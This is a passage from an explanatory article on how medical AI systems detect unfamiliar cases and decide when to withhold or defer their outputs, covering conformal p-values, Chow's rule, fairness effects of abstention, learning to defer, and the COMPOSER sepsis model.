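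The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training cases form one cloud, or one per class. Suppose a model learns from equal numbers of newborns, who weigh about 3.5 kg and have heart rates near 140, and adults, who weigh about 75 kg and have heart rates near 80. An eight-year-old who weighs 26 kg and has a heart rate of 90 falls between the two groups, where there are no training cases. But if we fit a single cloud to all the patients, the child's squared distance is only about 4, so the check doesn't flag the child as unfamiliar.

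A nearest-neighbour score would catch this case. It is the distance from the new patient to the k-th closest training patient. Setting k to 10, for example, keeps one odd training record from making an unusual patient look normal. Almost no training patients weigh close to 26 kg, so the distance is large. However, the software has to keep the training records, which may be confidential, and someone has to decide what difference in heart rate counts as much as a one-kilogram difference in weight.

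### Estimated density

A density estimator learns how common each combination of values was in the training data, and the system gives a signal when the density is low. For a single bell-shaped cloud, this ranks patients exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, because

log density = constant − D²/2.

More flexible estimators can follow clouds of other shapes. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the training data into a bell-shaped cloud, and computes the density from that. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar records less accurately than familiar ones, so the unfamiliarity score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. Researchers usually group this score with density estimates, although it is not strictly a density.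 *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* used reconstruction error to measure how different each patient was from those in another hospital's records.

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend density estimators for health records because classifiers are often overconfident. Their paper is mainly a guide to testing a detector on realistic cases. They suggest three kinds of test groups: patients whom the developers excluded for a fixed characteristic such as age, patients whose treatment or condition currently excludes them, and patients with a disease that the training data lacked.

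Zadorozhny and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records from Amsterdam, for a model that predicts readmission or death after discharge from intensive care. They trained the detectors on data from patients' last day in the unit. A normalising flow separated these patients almost perfectly from those still four or five days from discharge. It detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure with an AUROC of up to 97–98%, and COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 90%. The autoencoder's AUROC for COVID-19 patients was above 70%. The researchers also noted that, with any density method, if few training patients had the outcome the model predicts, new patients with that outcome may look unfamiliar, and the system may withhold its score from the people who need it most.

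Later results did not confirm the flow's advantage. On one intensive-care test in the 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, an autoencoder scored 79.4% and a flow scored 31.8%, much worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues explain why even a perfect density estimate can be the wrong measure. A rare case isn't necessarily from an unfamiliar population. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is depend on

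density among unfamiliar cases / density among familiar cases,

and an estimator that learned only from familiar cases supplies only the bottom half. Suppose a blood value averages 0 in familiar patients and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar patients, so a density detector treats them alike. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar patients as among familiar ones, and a value of −2 is about 400 times *less* common. To exploit this, the developer has to know in advance how the unfamiliar patients will differ.

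### Conformal p-values

A squared distance of 16.8 means little on its own, and the cut-off of 9.21 relied on a bell curve that real patients may not follow. A conformal p-value replaces the curve with a count. The developer sets aside some familiar cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases, and computes the unfamiliarity score for each. For a new case,

p = (number of calibration cases at least as strange as the new one + 1) / (number of calibration cases + 1).

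If 7 of 999 calibration cases are at least as strange as the new one, the new case's p-value is (7 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.008. A system with a threshold of 0.01 would flag the new case. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses a conformal step to decide when to withhold its score.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guarantee for a new case that comes from the same population as the calibration cases. The probability that its p-value is at or below a threshold t is at most t. A threshold of 0.01 therefore limits needless signals to 1% of familiar cases, whatever the developer's score or the distribution of the data. This holds because a familiar case is equally likely to have any rank when the cases are ordered by strangeness. In a group of 1,000 that includes the new case, the chance that it is among the ten strangest is 1%.

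The guarantee does not ensure that the system will catch unfamiliar cases. That depends entirely on the unfamiliarity score. If the developer used random numbers as the score, the rate of needless signals would still be 1%, but the system would catch only 1% of unfamiliar cases.

The limit also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration cases, and a hospital has just one set. With 999 calibration cases and a threshold of 0.01, the true rate of needless signals at a given hospital will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues developed a stricter version whose limit holds for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers. With only 50 calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 would never trigger a signal.

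Even if a detector gives needless signals for only 1% of familiar cases, most of its signals can be needless. Suppose a hospital assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches half of those. It gives 50 correct signals and about 99 needless ones, so about two-thirds of its signals are needless. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard statistical correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can limit that share on average. The procedure works on a batch of cases, so it suits a laboratory that processes samples overnight better than a ward that assesses patients one at a time.

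Conformal methods can also return a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one in, for example, 95% of cases. This guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* describes a system that diagnoses lung tumours from microscope slides and, for this reason, has a separate detector for unfamiliar cases. Its developers tested the detector on 698 slides from patients with other cancers.

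### Why far-off test cases flatter a detector

A detector's test results depend largely on which unfamiliar cases researchers choose. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports that its detector was 99% accurate on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images (photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures). The only error was a false positive on a brain scan. The developers acknowledge that they have not yet tested the detector on CT scans of the brain or on damaged MRI scans, the images most likely to slip past a busy radiographer.

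In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), researchers at the Korean company VUNO used 61,143 images to build and test detectors that separate photographs of the retina from other images, including skin photographs and brain scans. A deep network reached an AUROC of 100%, as did a simple program that measured 39 properties such as roundness, smoothness and whether the corners were dark. The simple program is a useful filter because it is fast and will stop a misfiled chest X-ray. Despite its perfect score, it may not flag a retina with a disease that the diagnostic model has never encountered, because that image is also round with dark corners.

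Researchers call cases like the misfiled X-ray "far" and cases like the new retinal disease "near". The 2023 intensive-care benchmark compared 24 detectors on both kinds. The results below are AUROCs for one database of 18,180 patients. In the far test, the unfamiliar patients came from a different database. In the near tests, the detectors were trained on data from either heart-unit patients or patients over 70, and the remaining patients counted as unfamiliar.

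| Score | Different database | Different unit | Aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 19.5% | 65.0% | 53.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.7% | 74.0% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Normalising flow | 87.4% | 31.8% | 51.6% |
| Autoencoder | 99.8% | 79.4% | 56.8% |

The first three rows use the same type of network, a ResNet. On the second database, which covers more hospitals and 54,826 patients, no detector separated the age groups much better than chance.

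The age test may be unfairly hard. Many patients of 68 have the same readings as patients of 72, and a model that works for one group should work for the other, so separating them may not be useful. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but point out that it doesn't explain the results on corrupted records, where values ten times too large were plainly wrong but still hard to detect.

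Roy and Ren found similar results with skin images in 2022. They trained a model on 26 common skin conditions and some rare ones, then tested it on 65 other rare conditions. Their best single model reached an AUROC of 79.4%, versus 75.6% for the simpler approach of putting all rare conditions in one extra class. If the scores followed bell curves, catching 95% of the rare cases would mean needlessly flagging about two-thirds of the common ones.

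Newer detectors have done better on near cases by concentrating on the relevant part of the image. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes a detector for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The model usually outlines something even when the scan shows no lung cancer. The detector takes the features from around that supposed tumour and passes them to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, trained on both lung cancer scans and other scans. As few as 20 of each were enough. In tests on 2,232 scans, the AUROC was above 99% for abdominal scans, which are far cases. For near cases, which were chest scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs or without COVID-19, it was above 93%, and 4 to 7 points higher than the next best method. On the bell-curve assumption,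 a detector with an AUROC of 93% that is set to catch 95% of near cases would still needlessly flag about a third of lung cancer patients.

*Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri's July 2026 doctoral thesis, brings together several studies of clinical prediction models. Like the earlier benchmark, it concludes that current methods detect obvious cases but are poor at detecting subtle shifts.

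### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The main objection to Digital Similarity Analysis, that even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not measure error, applies to all these scores. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure unfamiliarity either. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may compute much the same features for all three. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The dogs' features overlapped so heavily with the cats' that no formula applied to those features could have separated them well.

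They also argue that detecting unfamiliar cases can conflict with building a good model. Developers try to keep a model's answers stable when the lighting or the scanner changes. If they succeed, the change can't be detected from the answers, and often it doesn't need to be. Training the model to be uncertain about unusual images can also make it less accurate. In one of their tests, this reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar objects in a different style or quality.

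The results from skin photographs with ink marks support part of this objection. Purple ink reduced the skin model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Yet across the ink colours, Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between the loss of accuracy and how easily the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. A clinic that relied on this score would get few warnings about some of the marks that substantially reduced accuracy.

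One could argue that a signal is justified even when the model's output is correct, because the doctor learns from it that nobody has shown the model to work on patients like this one. This argument is good for a single patient but weaker for a busy ward, because staff will learn to ignore the signals if most of them accompany correct outputs.

Another reply is to use different scores for different problems, with top probability for ambiguous cases and distance for unfamiliar ones. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray classifier that computes four scores for each image, including both of these. Li and colleagues found that combined scores did not consistently beat single ones, because both kinds fail when familiar and unfamiliar cases have the same features.

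Developers can also train a separate detector on examples of the mistakes they expect, as Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did. This avoids the loss of accuracy because the main model is unchanged. Li and colleagues object that it works only if the unfamiliar cases resemble the examples. They gave a model pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and it then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan answer that many hospital failures are predictable, such as a filing error that sends an abdominal scan to a lung model. Their detector also reached an AUROC above 94% on scans from two groups it had not trained on, patients with COVID-19 and patients with breast cancer. The COVID-19 result is weaker evidence, because the training examples already included chest scans of patients without COVID-19.

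The best reply is to measure how error changes with unfamiliarity. An earlier paper, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), reduced each 3D scan to two numbers and found that large Mahalanobis distances identified scans that the model segmented badly. In the thesis, predictions were worse for unfamiliar patients both in intensive care and in a model of fall risk.

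The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026), which studied 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve through a blood vessel at five Dutch hospitals. The researchers used records from four hospitals to build a model of the risk of death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital as the test site. They used an autoencoder to score how unfamiliar each patient was, then divided the patients at the test hospital into ten equal groups by that score.

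Prediction error rose with unfamiliarity at all five hospitals. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually across the nine more familiar groups of patients and sharply in the least familiar one, so a threshold between them would withhold the worst predictions and keep most of the others. At Hospitals 2 and 3, few patients were highly unfamiliar, and the researchers considered the model usable if a detector withheld predictions for those patients. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, a substantial share of patients were highly unfamiliar, and the researchers recommended adapting the model because flagging so many patients would make it much less useful.

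The increase in error probably overstates how much worse the model performed. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival). This score also rises when deaths become more common. Even a perfectly accurate prediction has an expected score of 0.03 when the risk is 3% and 0.09 when it is 10%. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, part of the increase would have occurred even with a perfect model.

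At Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, the model's extra error shrank or disappeared once the researchers reweighted the patients to resemble those in the training data, so unfamiliarity explained most of it. At Hospital 5, much of the extra error remained. The model was less accurate there even for patients who looked familiar, and an unfamiliarity score would not have flagged those predictions.

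## Choosing when the system should withhold its output

Someone has to set the confidence or unfamiliarity score at which a system withholds its output. The best threshold depends on the harm from a wrong answer, the harm from a missing answer and how common the thing the system looks for is. It also depends on what happens to the withheld cases, because a person still has to decide them, and far more of them may come from some groups than from others.

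### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from Chow's 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and withholding the answer costs d. If the model's most probable answer has probability p, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, the probability that it is wrong. The system should therefore answer only when

1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d.

If a dermatologist's review is considered a fifth as bad as an error, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. The mole sorter then returns "malignant" when the probability of malignancy is at least 80%, returns "benign" when it is at most 20%, and withholds its answer in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond the threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. If d were 0.5 or more, the sorter would never withhold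 an answer, because one of its two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

The derivation assumes accurate probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers impossible to obtain exactly in practice. A change in the base rate is one common cause of error. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests AI models on brain scans, warns that decisions based on a model's probabilities shift when the balance of classes shifts. Suppose the developers trained the mole sorter on equal numbers of malignant and benign moles, and it gives one mole an 80% probability of malignancy, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 2% of moles are malignant, the odds start at 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds for this mole are 4 to 49, a probability of about 8%. With d at 0.2, Chow's rule labels the mole "malignant" at 80% and "benign" at 8%.

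Because confident errors such as the rash pass this rule, a clinic also needs the unfamiliarity check, with its own threshold.

### When one error is worse than the other

Calling a melanoma benign does more harm than taking a biopsy of a harmless mole. Let p now stand for the probability that the mole is malignant, F for the cost of a false positive and M for the cost of a miss. Returning "benign" has an expected cost of p × M, and returning "malignant" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Comparing each with d gives two thresholds:

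- return "benign" if p ≤ d/M;
- return "malignant" if p ≥ 1 − d/F;
- otherwise withhold the answer.

If an unnecessary biopsy has a weight of 1, a missed melanoma 20 and a dermatologist's review 0.2, the sorter should return "benign" only when the probability of melanoma is 1% or lower, and "malignant" only when it is 80% or higher. Giving a miss a weight of 20 instead of 1 lowers the "benign" threshold from 20% to 1% and does not change the "malignant" threshold.

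These figures assume a quick review. If the waiting list is three months long, withholding might cost 4 for a patient with a melanoma and still 0.2 for a patient without one. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this situation. The lower threshold barely changes, to 1.2%, but the upper one falls from 80% to 17%. At a probability of 30%, sending the patient straight for a biopsy has an expected cost of 0.7, while putting her on the waiting list has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.34. A clinic with a long waiting list should therefore withhold less often and send more patients directly for biopsy.

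The penalty for withholding an output can also vary from case to case, and Chow's rule still works if the threshold varies with it, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty depend on how busy the human reviewers are. A threshold that works when reviewers have little waiting may be wrong when they have a backlog of 200 photographs.

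The harms are more extreme for a camera that looks for guns at a school entrance. Suppose that sending armed officers to a pupil with an umbrella counts as a harm of 1, missing a gun as 1,000, and taking a few seconds of a guard's time to look at the picture as 0.01. The software should then act by itself only if the probability of a gun is at least 99%, when it should raise an alert, or at most 1 in 100,000, when it should dismiss the object. It should send everything in between to the guard. If no guard is on duty, raising an alert has a lower expected harm than staying silent whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. About 999 of every 1,000 alerts raised at that probability would be false.

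Nobody can measure how many false alerts are as bad as one missed gun, but every threshold implies a number. A school that buys a detector with a factory setting has therefore accepted the manufacturer's number, probably without seeing it.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Developers who can't agree on costs can start from the tradeoff itself. They rank the test cases from most to least confident, withhold the least confident ones in steps, and record the error rate among the remaining answers at each step. That error rate is the selective risk, and plotting it against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. An invented test of the mole sorter on 1,000 photographs might give these points:

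| Coverage | Answers | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

A clinic can choose a working point from this in several ways. If it can tolerate errors in at most 4% of answers, it has to accept 50% coverage. If its dermatologist can review only 200 of the photographs, it has to accept a risk of 6.3%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes this second approach, which fixes a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest risk, as standard.

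If the clinic does know its costs, it can use Chow's rule to choose how many photographs to withhold. The system was wrong on 50 of the first 200 photographs withheld, or one in four, and on 30 of the next 300, or one in ten. With d at 0.2, only the first batch is worth reviewing, so the clinic should stop at 80% coverage. It couldn't find this point from the selective risk alone, which keeps falling after further reviews stop being worthwhile. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty and fairness methods, notes that a model can easily achieve optimal performance if it is allowed to withhold nearly everything.

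The ordinary curve also counts misses and false positives as the same kind of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Accuracy rose from 68.3% at full coverage to 85.2% at 25% coverage, which kept only the quarter of images the model was most confident about. Most of the gain came from normal images, as the share correctly cleared rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. At 25% coverage, the model still detected only 61.1% of the abnormal images. A hospital that read only the accuracy curve could wrongly conclude that the model is safe to use unsupervised on confident cases.

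A breast-screening trial shows how to compare two settings. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI selected mammograms for an additional human reading. At the setting the researchers used, it selected 1,345 examinations, which led to 55 recalls for further tests and 11 additional cancers. They calculated that a stricter setting would have selected 896, with 45 recalls and 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser setting therefore required 449 more readings and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer. At an average of 59 seconds each, the extra readings would take a specialist about seven hours, which many screening programmes would consider worthwhile. But one cancer is too few for a reliable estimate, and the difference could be larger or disappear with another year's patients.

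A threshold can look better than it is if developers choose it on the same cases they use to report its performance. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to answer questions about women's health. The researchers avoided this problem by setting the thresholds on one group of questions, then testing them unchanged on another. One of the thresholds minimises the average of the two error rates, so it treats a needless refusal and an unsafe answer as equally bad.

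### When the thing looked for is rare

An invented gun detector examines 100,000 objects, one of which is a gun. It detects 95% of guns and raises a false alert on 0.1% of other objects. The expected numbers are

false alerts = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

correct alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

positive predictive value = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

The detector classifies 99.9% of objects correctly, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. To make half the alerts correct, its makers would have to cut false alerts to about one per 105,000 objects, a hundredth of the present rate. The same arithmetic applies to police face searches, which compare one picture with very many people, and to alerts in schools, for which a later section gives real counts.

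Suppose the school adds an applicability check that stops alerts on pictures the detector wasn't built for, such as blurred or badly lit ones. The check stops 80% of the false alerts and 5% of the correct ones. About 20 false alerts remain, and the positive predictive value rises to about 4%. If the check stopped 20% of the correct alerts instead, the value would still be nearly 4%. The difference is easier to see over 10 million objects, 100 of them guns:

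| | Alerts on guns | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Check stops 5% of correct alerts | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Check stops 20% of correct alerts | 76 | 2,000 | 3.7% |

Both checks prevent 8,000 false alerts. The first also withholds alerts for about 5 real guns, or one for every 1,700 false alerts avoided, and the second withholds alerts for 19, or one for every 420. If a missed gun is as bad as 1,000 false alerts, as in the example above, the first check is worth having and the second does more harm than good. The positive predictive value is nearly the same with either check, so a school should also ask the vendor what share of alerts for real guns the check would withhold.

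This calculation treats every stopped alert as lost. A guard who looks at the stopped alerts, about 80 for every 100,000 objects, may still find the gun, but only by looking soon enough and recognising it.

### Who handles the withheld cases

Withholding works best when a good service already exists to handle the withheld cases. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past screening examinations. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used half the data to set thresholds and half to test them. If the AI's reading was certain, it stood alone. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram, as they now do for every woman. The AI's readings were certain in 38% of examinations, and in these its AUROC was 96%, against 87% in the rest. With this strategy, the programme would have found 6.6 cancers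 per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.7, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9.

Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. This does them little harm because two radiologists read their scans as usual, but in a region with no radiologists, the same threshold would leave them waiting for a reading.

The person who receives a withheld case may also handle it worse than usual. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, withheld the AI predictions likely to mislead them, and told them it had done so. This reduced the damage from wrong predictions overall, but the clinicians more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), they missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. The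 cost d in Chow's rule therefore has to include the human's errors as well as their time.

### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that withholding output when a model is uncertain affects groups unequally, because that uncertainty is concentrated in groups under-represented in its training data. These groups may get fewer answers, and the answers they do get may be less accurate.

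In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested accuracy on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to learn shortcuts. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

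In a collection of sentence pairs, the model had to judge how one sentence relates logically to the other. Halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system withheld more. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to top probability.

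Abstention removes only low-confidence answers, so accuracy can fall if a shortcut makes the model confidently wrong about a group, because those errors stay. Jones and colleagues describe this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. They proved that when a group's margins have a regular, symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve, abstention raises the group's accuracy if the model is right about more than half of the group and lowers it if the model is right about fewer than half. The table applies this result to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width, with a threshold of one standard deviation.

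| Accuracy with every case answered | Coverage after the threshold | Accuracy among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The 60% group gains from abstention but falls further behind the 80% group, and it also gets fewer answers.

Jones and colleagues tested how much of the gap was due to the way the models distributed their abstentions. They compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the group with the worst results. *FairlyUncertain* reported a compatible result using other methods and data. Abstention reduced the overall error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups, and on five of six fairness measures the best method was one that never abstained.

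Unequal coverage can depend on which confidence score the developer picks. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) asked three models that classify pictures by matching them with written descriptions to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. They set one threshold meant to let the models answer 80% of pictures. When the score was the gap between the two best-matching classes, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. The researchers swapped the backgrounds and found that the scenery behind the bird affected this score. Using the best class's score alone cut the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

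The improvement did not carry over to a second collection, of everyday objects in six settings. The same change raised the error rate in the worst of these settings by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one of the models it did no better than adding random noise to the original score. Noise is a sensible minimum standard because a random score ignores group membership, which evens out coverage but lets more errors through.

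A group can also lose coverage without being harder to predict. In *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026), a model marked 35.7% of rural and primary-care records as highly uncertain, compared with 13.1% of records from specialist hospitals. Its accuracy was 85.5% on the first group and 82.6% on the second. The paper presents the extra flags as desirable in trustworthy AI, which is reasonable if each flag brings in a specialist. But if the system withheld its output instead, rural patients would lose the tool nearly three times as often, even though it was at least as accurate for them and their clinics are the least likely to have a specialist nearby.

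Whether similar abstention rates across groups are fair depends on what happens after the system abstains. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) predicted whether pupils would answer their next maths question correctly. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points. The abstention rate was between 16% and 23% at every level of ability, and was lowest for the weakest pupils. Mitton and colleagues count this in the system's favour, because it does not hand weak pupils to the teacher by default. But if a teacher looks at each withheld case, the weakest pupils get slightly less of the teacher's attention than the others.

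### Proposed remedies

Jones and colleagues recommend making the model about equally accurate for all groups before adding abstention. They retrained their models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, though small shortfalls remained in two of the five collections. The method requires group labels in the training data, and a hospital may have recorded its patients' sex but not which of them already had a chest tube when the X-ray was taken.

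*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) gives a mathematical condition for models that predict a quantity, such as blood pressure. If the condition holds, each group's average squared error falls as the system withholds its least certain predictions. The condition is that the features the model computes already contain everything that group membership could add to the prediction. Developers can train towards this condition, but they will find it hard to confirm that they have met it if they have little data on a group.

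Another approach is to change the threshold and leave the model as it is. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that such differences arise at the decision threshold shared by all patients. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method that lets the user set a separate abstention rate for each group and requires that the answers not favour any group. The method needs each person's group as an input at prediction time. It also assumes that someone will handle the withheld cases accurately and fairly, which is often in doubt.

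*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most methods check only broad groups, such as men and women, and that abstaining when confidence is low penalises small subgroups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when there is enough evidence to reject both a consistent "yes" and a consistent "no" for a subgroup. Small subgroups then still get predictions, but a very small subgroup rarely has enough data to reject either answer, so the system may keep answering where it has the least evidence.

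### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives withholding a fixed cost, as though the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed cost with an estimate of how likely that person is to be right. If the model's top probability is p and the human's probability of being right is q, the system should defer when

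p ≤ q.

If the human's time also counts as a loss c, the condition becomes p ≤ q − c. Suppose the mole sorter's top probability for a certain kind of mole is 70%. With d at 0.2, Chow's rule would withhold the answer. But if dermatologists are right about only 65% of such moles from a photograph, deferring to them makes an error more likely. For another mole, the sorter's top probability of 90% would pass Chow's threshold, but a dermatologist who is right 98% of the time should still see it if c is less than 0.08.

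Training a model together with its deferral rule can work better than training the model first and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the human's. Mozannar and Sontag show this with an invented example in which a simple model can't learn both of two groups of cases, and an expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the model is trained alone to reduce its average error over all cases, it ends up poor at both groups. Joint training lets it specialize in the smaller group, because the larger one can be left to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network, and training rewards that output on cases the expert got right. The developer therefore needs a record of the expert's past decisions, with the correct answers.

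Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small program built to work without changing the model. It learns from past cases, using the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis from a later test. For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinicians were more often right, and it defers to the clinicians in the ranges where they did better. Because cancers are rare and the data are limited, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.

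On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard two readers with arbitration, found as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the model's score could have improved results significantly. The benefit depends on whether the model and the clinicians make different mistakes, and whether the model's score indicates which cases those mistakes occur in.

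Researchers rarely examine deferral and group differences together. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that medical imaging benchmarks test one or the other. An average gain from deferral could therefore hide the fact that neither the model nor the clinician is reliable for some group.

The human's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that learns the usual pattern over a session and also uses feedback on the person's recent answers. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose fatigue they exaggerated to make differences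 between methods visible. The AUROC of the combined system rose from 79.2% to 83.6%. When they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday pictures, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance.

A system of this kind gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If it infers that a radiologist is tired and stops sending her cases, it may not detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that a hospital could use the records to monitor its staff, and that human oversight shrinks when the system takes over more cases, which is dangerous if the model is making the mistakes.

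Learning to defer does not replace an applicability check, because it estimates how well the model and the human perform from familiar cases. CoDoC uses only the model's score. If the mole sorter gives a picture of a rash a score of 95%, and the sorter has usually beaten the dermatologists on moles with that score, CoDoC will accept the sorter's answer. The clinic therefore has to check for unfamiliar pictures first and send any it finds to a person, even if that person is not very good at rashes.

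## Adding an "indeterminate" answer to a sepsis alert

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 350,000 die, according to UC San Diego Health (2024) in *AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis, Saves Lives*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality. Hospitals therefore want software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff before a doctor would suspect sepsis.

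COMPOSER, a model built at the University of California San Diego, checks whether a patient's data resemble the data it was trained on before it estimates the risk of sepsis. If they don't, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. Two San Diego emergency departments began using it in December 2022, and fewer of their sepsis patients died than expected. Nobody has shown how much of that difference was due to the indeterminate answer, which the nurses' alert doesn't display.

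### Harm from false and missed alerts

Older warning systems count simple signs, such as fever and a fast pulse. Many patients show at least two of the four standard signs during an ordinary hospital stay. An emergency physician quoted in Scientific American says staff turn such alerts off without acknowledging them. Another common score, which measures damage to six organ systems, often detects sepsis only after significant damage, according to Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

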